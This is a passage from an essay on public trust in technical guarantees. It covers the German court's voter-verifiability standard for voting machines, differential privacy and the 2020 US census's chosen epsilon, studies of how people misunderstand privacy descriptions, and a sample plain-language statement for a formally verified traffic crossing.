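The court also had a practical reason. Anyone falsifying a paper election has to tamper with many ballots and will probably get caught. But one change to a voting machine's software can affect every vote on that machine, or on every machine with the same program, and nobody in the polling station would notice.

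According to the judgment, none of these can replace the citizen's own check:

- a message on the screen that the machine has registered the vote
- a printout of the totals
- official tests of a sample machine, or of the machines in use before the election
- secure storage and criminal penalties
- publication of test reports or source code

In the court's view, publishing source code contributes little because only specialists can evaluate it, and they do so long before anyone votes. The same reasoning would apply to a published proof.

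The judgment doesn't ban voting computers, as the Federal Returning Officer's *Voting machines* points out. A machine may, for example, print each vote on paper for the voter to read, and officials can keep the paper for a recount. This lets people check software they can't read. Suppose 20 of a city's 200 machines count wrongly. If citizens choose 30 machines at random and count the paper by hand, the chance that they miss all 20 is about 3%.

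The court left open whether other technical methods could meet its standard. It also allowed exceptions that serve other constitutional aims, such as postal voting, which is harder to observe but lets more people take part. In *Use of voting computers in 2005 Bundestag election unconstitutional* (2009), the court explained that the 2005 result stood because nothing suggested that the machines had malfunctioned or been manipulated.

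### Relying on experts who compete

The German parliament had rejected the complaints before they reached the court. Parliament relied on the interior ministry, which said that manipulation was possible in theory but that the safeguards ruled it out as effectively as in a paper election. Citizens had to trust officials on this, and the officials had kept the test reports secret.

Open review by competing experts is a better standard than the court's. Anyone may examine the system, and some of those who do would gain from finding a fault. Most people who believe the Riemann hypothesis rely on something like this, and outsiders found the 2019 flaws in the Swiss voting system the same way. Paper elections also depend on trust, because no voter can watch every polling station. Voters rely on the people who were there, including supporters of rival parties.

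A voter who relies on others to watch a paper count could have watched it herself. That takes an evening, whereas learning enough cryptography to review a voting system takes years. If she distrusts the experts as a group, she has no way to check what they tell her. Reviewers of published code also can't tell what a particular machine is running on election day.

The German court's standard seems right to me for elections, because the losing side has to accept the result and may have little faith in experts. Swiss voters can check their return codes without any expertise, but checking the count takes specialist software, so a system like theirs would probably not meet the standard. Aircraft and cryptographic libraries could not meet it. For those, open review is probably the best the public can get, provided that it really is open.

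### A privacy guarantee with a number in it

Citizens can recount paper ballots, but they can't check a census table against the answers behind it. The census office has to keep those answers confidential, so citizens have to rely on a guarantee. The best-known mathematical guarantee is *differential privacy*, which limits how much published statistics can reveal about any one person.

Publishing only totals doesn't provide such a limit. Dwork, a pioneer of differential privacy, warns in *An American privacy emergency* (2026) that grouped figures can still reveal individual ones. The following example is adapted from that article, with made-up numbers. Two towns, North Bend and South Bend, each have one brewery and one bottling company, and the statistics office publishes only totals for pairs of businesses.

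| Published total | Employees |
|---|---|
| Both businesses in North Bend | 17 |
| Both businesses in South Bend | 29 |
| The two breweries | 32 |
| The two bottling companies | 14 |
| The two publicly owned businesses (North Bend's brewery and South Bend's bottling company) | 21 |

Adding the breweries' 32 employees to the publicly owned businesses' 21 gives 53, which counts the North Bend brewery's employees twice and those of each South Bend business once. Subtracting South Bend's 29 employees leaves 24, which is twice the number at the North Bend brewery. That brewery therefore has exactly 12 employees, although nobody published that number.

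Differential privacy prevents exact deductions like this by adding random noise. A program that publishes statistics is ε-differentially private if, for every two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's data, and for every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[the output from D is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[the output from D′ is in S]

One person's data can change the probability of any output by at most a factor of e^ε, where e is about 2.718 and ε (epsilon) is a number that someone has to choose. A smaller ε gives more privacy but needs more noise.

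To publish a single count c, such as the number of people in a town with diabetes, the program picks a number x at random with probability proportional to e^(−ε|x − c|) and publishes it, so numbers far from c are unlikely. Adding or removing one person changes c by at most 1, so |x − c| changes by at most 1 and the probability of publishing x changes by at most a factor of e^ε, as the definition requires. The published number is wrong by 1/ε on average, which is 1 person if ε is 1 and 10 people if ε is 0.1.

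We can translate ε into what a snooper could learn. Suppose an insurer thinks there is a 1% chance that you are in a database of patients, which means odds of 1 to 99. Seeing the published statistics can multiply those odds by at most e^ε. If ε is 1, they rise to at most 2.72 to 99, or a 2.7% chance. If ε is 5, they can reach 148 to 99, or a 60% chance.

| ε | e^ε | A 1% suspicion rises to at most | A 50% suspicion rises to at most |
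|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% | 73% |
| 5 | 148 | 60% | 99.3% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 99.6% | 99.995% |

Whether a given ε is small enough is a matter of judgement. *Small Count Privacy and Large Count Utility in Data Publishing* (2012) objects even to an ε of about 1.1, which had been suggested as reasonable, because it could let someone become 75% confident that a particular person is in the data.

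The guarantee also doesn't cover everything a stranger could learn about you. If a census shows that nearly everyone on an island speaks Gaelic, a stranger can guess that a particular islander does, whether or not she filled in the form. And if the office stores the original answers, the noise doesn't protect them from theft.

### The 2020 American census

American law forbids the Census Bureau to publish anything that would identify a particular person's data. From 1990 the bureau protected people partly by swapping some records between places. It still published exact population counts for every census block, and occupied blocks have only about 49 people on average. The bureau's *Protecting the Confidentiality of the 2020 Census Redistricting Data* (2021) says these exact counts were the key to working backwards from the tables to the people. According to *Consistency of Data Products*,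 a report by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the American government, the bureau changed its method because modern computers had made such attacks practical.

For the 2020 census, the U.S. Census Bureau added noise to the counts and then adjusted them to make the tables consistent with each other. It kept a few numbers exact, including each state's total population and the number of housing units in each block.

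The Census Bureau published its values of ε, which rose during testing. Its *New Demonstration Data Will Feature Higher Privacy-loss Budget, Satisfies Redistricting Accuracy Targets* (2021) gives the earlier values, and the bureau announced the final ones that June (Census Bureau, 2021).

| Version | ε for data on people | ε for data on housing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First four test versions | 4.0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
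| April 2021 test version | 10.3 | 1.9 | 12.2 |
| Final redistricting data | 17.14 | 2.47 | 19.61 |

The ε values for separate releases add up because a snooper can combine the releases. The bureau raised ε to make the data more accurate. The California Department of Finance's *Disclosure Avoidance Through Differential Privacy* describes one of the bureau's targets. In places with at least 500 people, the share of the largest racial or ethnic group had to be within 5 percentage points of the original figure at least 95% of the time.

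With ε at 17.14, e^ε is about 28 million, and the formula allows a suspicion of 1% to rise to 99.9996%. The bureau also used a slightly looser definition, which allows a tiny chance of exceeding that limit. The theorem therefore holds but guarantees almost nothing. The data may still have been protected, because the formula describes the worst case, in which a snooper combines every table and already knows nearly everything else. The National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023) says only that the protection achieved at such high values is "harder to know". A newspaper that reported a mathematical guarantee of privacy without giving ε would have misled its readers.

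#### The argument over accuracy

Most critics worried instead that the noise did too much damage. Alabama sued unsuccessfully to stop the method. States use census data to draw electoral districts with nearly equal populations, and districts that are equal in the published data probably aren't equal in the confidential data. *Understanding and Mitigating the Impacts of Differentially Private Census Data* (2024) cites a finding that about 5% of computer-generated plans for Louisiana's state senate would have broken the population limit for this reason. By contrast, Cohen, Duchin and colleagues (2022) studied reconstructed data for Texas in *Census TopDown* and found that mapmakers could still draw balanced districts and detect racially polarised voting, which matters for enforcing the Voting Rights Act.

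In June 2026 the Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) banned adding noise to any new statistics from the Census Bureau or the Bureau of Economic Analysis. The agencies must instead make figures less detailed, for example by rounding or grouping them, and may withhold figures only as a last resort. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) explains that noise had raised concerns about whether the statistics were accurate and trustworthy. The order doesn't affect the 2020 data, and the bureau plans to release a trial version of its new approach for the 2030 census in mid-2027.

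Dwork, with the support of other leading researchers, argues that the order will lead to less useful statistics, weaker protection or both, and that it serves political interests. As evidence, Dwork quotes a think tank founded by the White House budget director, which had complained that differential privacy would make it impossible to determine individuals' citizenship status. Many other data experts doubt that the bureau can protect people and still publish useful local figures, according to Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026).

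Critics of noise have a fair point about accuracy, but grouping figures doesn't necessarily keep them secret, as the two breweries show. Grouping also has no equivalent of ε, so the public can't tell how much protection it is getting. With differential privacy, an agency can publish its method and ε without weakening the guarantee. The Census Bureau also released the noisy counts from before its final adjustments, in the *2020 Census Redistricting Data (P.L. 94-171) Noisy Measurement File*, so outsiders could study what the adjustments did.

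When a committee of Census Bureau officials set ε at 19.61, it decided how much privacy to give up for better maps. The Data Foundation's *Department of Commerce's Order on Disclosure Avoidance* warns that technical work can obscure a policy choice, and ε is a good example. Few Americans would have known what 19.61 meant or that they could object to it.

#### Whether the result is anonymous

Legal tests usually have a yes-or-no answer. Under American census law, the test is whether a publication identifies someone's data. Under European data protection law, it is whether anyone could identify a person by means they are reasonably likely to use. Differential privacy instead limits probabilities by an amount that depends on a parameter, ε, and neither law sets a maximum ε.

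In *Epsilon-Differential Privacy, and a Two-Step Test for Quantifying Reidentification Risk*, Reitinger and Deshpande (2023) propose a legal test that would connect differential privacy to the legal concept of anonymity by measuring the risk of re-identification. Until lawmakers or courts adopt a test like this, "differentially private" can't be taken to mean "anonymous". Statistics with an ε of 0.1 have a strong claim to be anonymous. With an ε of 20, the formula provides almost no support for that claim, and a lawyer would need other evidence, such as the results of experts' attempts to identify people. The original answers remain personal data whatever ε is.

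### What people think a guarantee covers

Cummings, Kaptchuk and Redmiles (2021) surveyed 2,424 Americans online about sharing their salary or medical history for *I need a better description*. In the first of two surveys, 1,216 people said which possible leaks they would want to understand better before deciding whether to share. The table compares their answers with what a typical system prevents. In a *central* system, the organisation collects the real answers and adds noise to what it publishes. In a *local* system, each person's device adds noise before sending anything.

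| Possible leak | People who wanted to know more | Central system prevents it? | Local system prevents it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another organisation receives the data | 60% | No | Yes |
| The organisation itself learns the answer | 55% | No | Yes |
| Hackers steal it | 52% | No | Yes |
| One of its data analysts sees it | 44% | No | Yes |
| Published charts reveal it | 41% | Yes | Yes |
| Police get it with a court order | 40% | No | Yes |

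A central system like the census prevents only one of these leaks, and fewer people cared about it than about most of the others.

For the second survey, the researchers collected 76 published descriptions of differential privacy and wrote or chose six short ones to represent them. They showed each of 1,208 people either one of the six or no description. They didn't tell anyone whether the system was central or local, because real descriptions rarely include this.

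People who read a description with the phrase "incur almost no risk by joining the dataset" were more likely to believe that hackers couldn't get their data (odds ratio 2.58). If 20% of people believed this without a description, about 39% would believe it after reading that one. This belief is wrong for a central system. Overall, people answered only about half the questions correctly for a central system, and fewer than half for a local one.

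None of the six descriptions made people significantly more willing to share their data, but specific information did in the first survey. Among people who cared about hackers, the odds of sharing were nearly three times as high for those told there was no risk of a hack as for those told the risk was high. In four online experiments, Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2020, *Towards Effective Differential Privacy Communication for Users' Data Sharing Decision and Comprehension*) similarly found that people understood descriptions of the consequences better than descriptions of the method.

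#### Explaining ε

Nanayakkara, Smart and colleagues (2023), in *What Are the Chances?*, tested three ways to explain ε to 963 people. The scenario involved an employee deciding whether to give information for a manager's performance review. One explanation gave two numbers:

- If you don't take part, x out of 100 possible reports will lead your manager to believe you gave a certain answer.
- If you do take part and give that answer, y out of 100 will.

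We can work out these numbers for a simple count. Suppose the manager knows how everyone else answered, and guesses your answer from whichever of the two possible true counts is closer to the published one. She guesses wrong when the noise moves the published count more than one half towards the other possible count, which has a probability of ½e^(−ε/2). With ε at 0.5, x is 39 and y is 61. With ε at 5, they are 4 and 96, and taking part would almost certainly reveal your answer.

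The first explanation gave the odds, the second added a picture with 100 icons, and the third showed examples of possible reports. People understood the risk better with either version of the odds than with the examples. Compared with an existing explanation that left out ε, the odds also made people feel better informed and more willing to share their data. They became less willing as ε rose, as people should if they understand the explanation.

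However, no explanation made people feel that they understood the protection much better. *Don't Look at the Data!* (2023) describes the opposite problem in earlier research, where people said they understood an explanation but did badly when tested. An agency therefore learns little about whether people have understood a statement by asking them if it is clear.

More recent work looks at what else an explanation should include. In a study by Smart and colleagues, as summarized in slides by Nanayakkara (2023), explaining where the noise is added improved trust. *We Need a Standard* (2025) reports on consultations with experts about a standard privacy label for differential privacy. It also reviews studies in which illustrations and animations helped people understand, and one in which people less comfortable with numbers often struggled to follow numerical explanations.

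Fairness has the same problem. In *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics*, Saha, Schumann and colleagues (2020) point out that nobody knew whether the public agreed with mathematical definitions of fairness, or even understood them. They used an online survey to measure non-experts' understanding. An agency that asks people to choose between predictive parity and equal error rates should therefore first check that they can tell which of two example systems satisfies each one, because people who can't may choose whichever name sounds fairer.

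#### The words "formally verified"

None of these studies tested how people react to the words "formally verified". In the closest comparison, Cummings and colleagues used a survey description of differential privacy as the "gold standard" and the strongest guarantee available, without saying what it guaranteed. This description made people more likely to believe that hackers couldn't get their data, with an odds ratio of 1.94. Cryspen's promise of "the highest level of assurance" for libcrux was similar praise. I expect "formally verified" to similarly lead people to assume that the proof covers whatever worries them most, but somebody should test this. The experiments in which people misread temporal logic suggest that printing the formula next to the label wouldn't help much.

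### A one-page public statement

It is better to tell readers what the proof means for them and leave out the label. Here is a statement for the pedestrian crossing, with invented details.

| Mill Road crossing | |
|---|---|
| **What we have proved** | The car light and the walker light are never green together. After the walker light turns red, cars get a red light for at least 10 more seconds. The walker light turns green again within 90 seconds. |
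| **What we assume** | The computer in the control box works, its clock keeps time, and the lamps do what the computer tells them. |
| **Parts covered** | The program in the control box. We test the wiring and lamps twice a year, but they aren't part of the proof. |
| **Version and date** | Program 2.3, proved on 14 September 2026. If we change the program, this statement no longer applies and we will replace it. |
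| **Who checked it** | The supplier wrote the proof. A university laboratory, paid by the city, ran it again and confirmed that the box contains program 2.3. Residents and road engineers reviewed the promises in the first row. |
| **What we have not proved** | That drivers stop at red. That everyone has time to cross: if you step off the kerb just before the light turns red, you need to walk at 0.8 metres a second to cross the 8 metres in 10 seconds, and some people are slower. |
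| **If something is wrong** | If you see both lights green, or wait more than 90 seconds, call the number on the pole at any time. We publish every report and our answer. |

The road authority, not the supplier, should sign the statement, because the authority decided to rely on the proof. The last row also gives people something they can check themselves, by eye or with a watch, as the German court required for elections.

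The row about what isn't proved will probably be the hardest to get right, because an agency could bury the important gaps in a long list. The row should start with whatever the public is most likely to assume is covered, which the agency can find out with surveys like the one by Cummings and colleagues. For the census, the first item might be that differential privacy doesn't stop hackers from stealing the original answers. A census statement should also give ε, name who chose it, and explain it with two numbers out of 100.

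Before publishing a statement, the agency can test it on a few dozen people who haven't seen it. They read it and mark claims as true or false, such as "the proof shows that cars will stop" and "the proof still applies after a software update". If many people mark either one as true, the agency should rewrite the part that misled them and test it on new readers.
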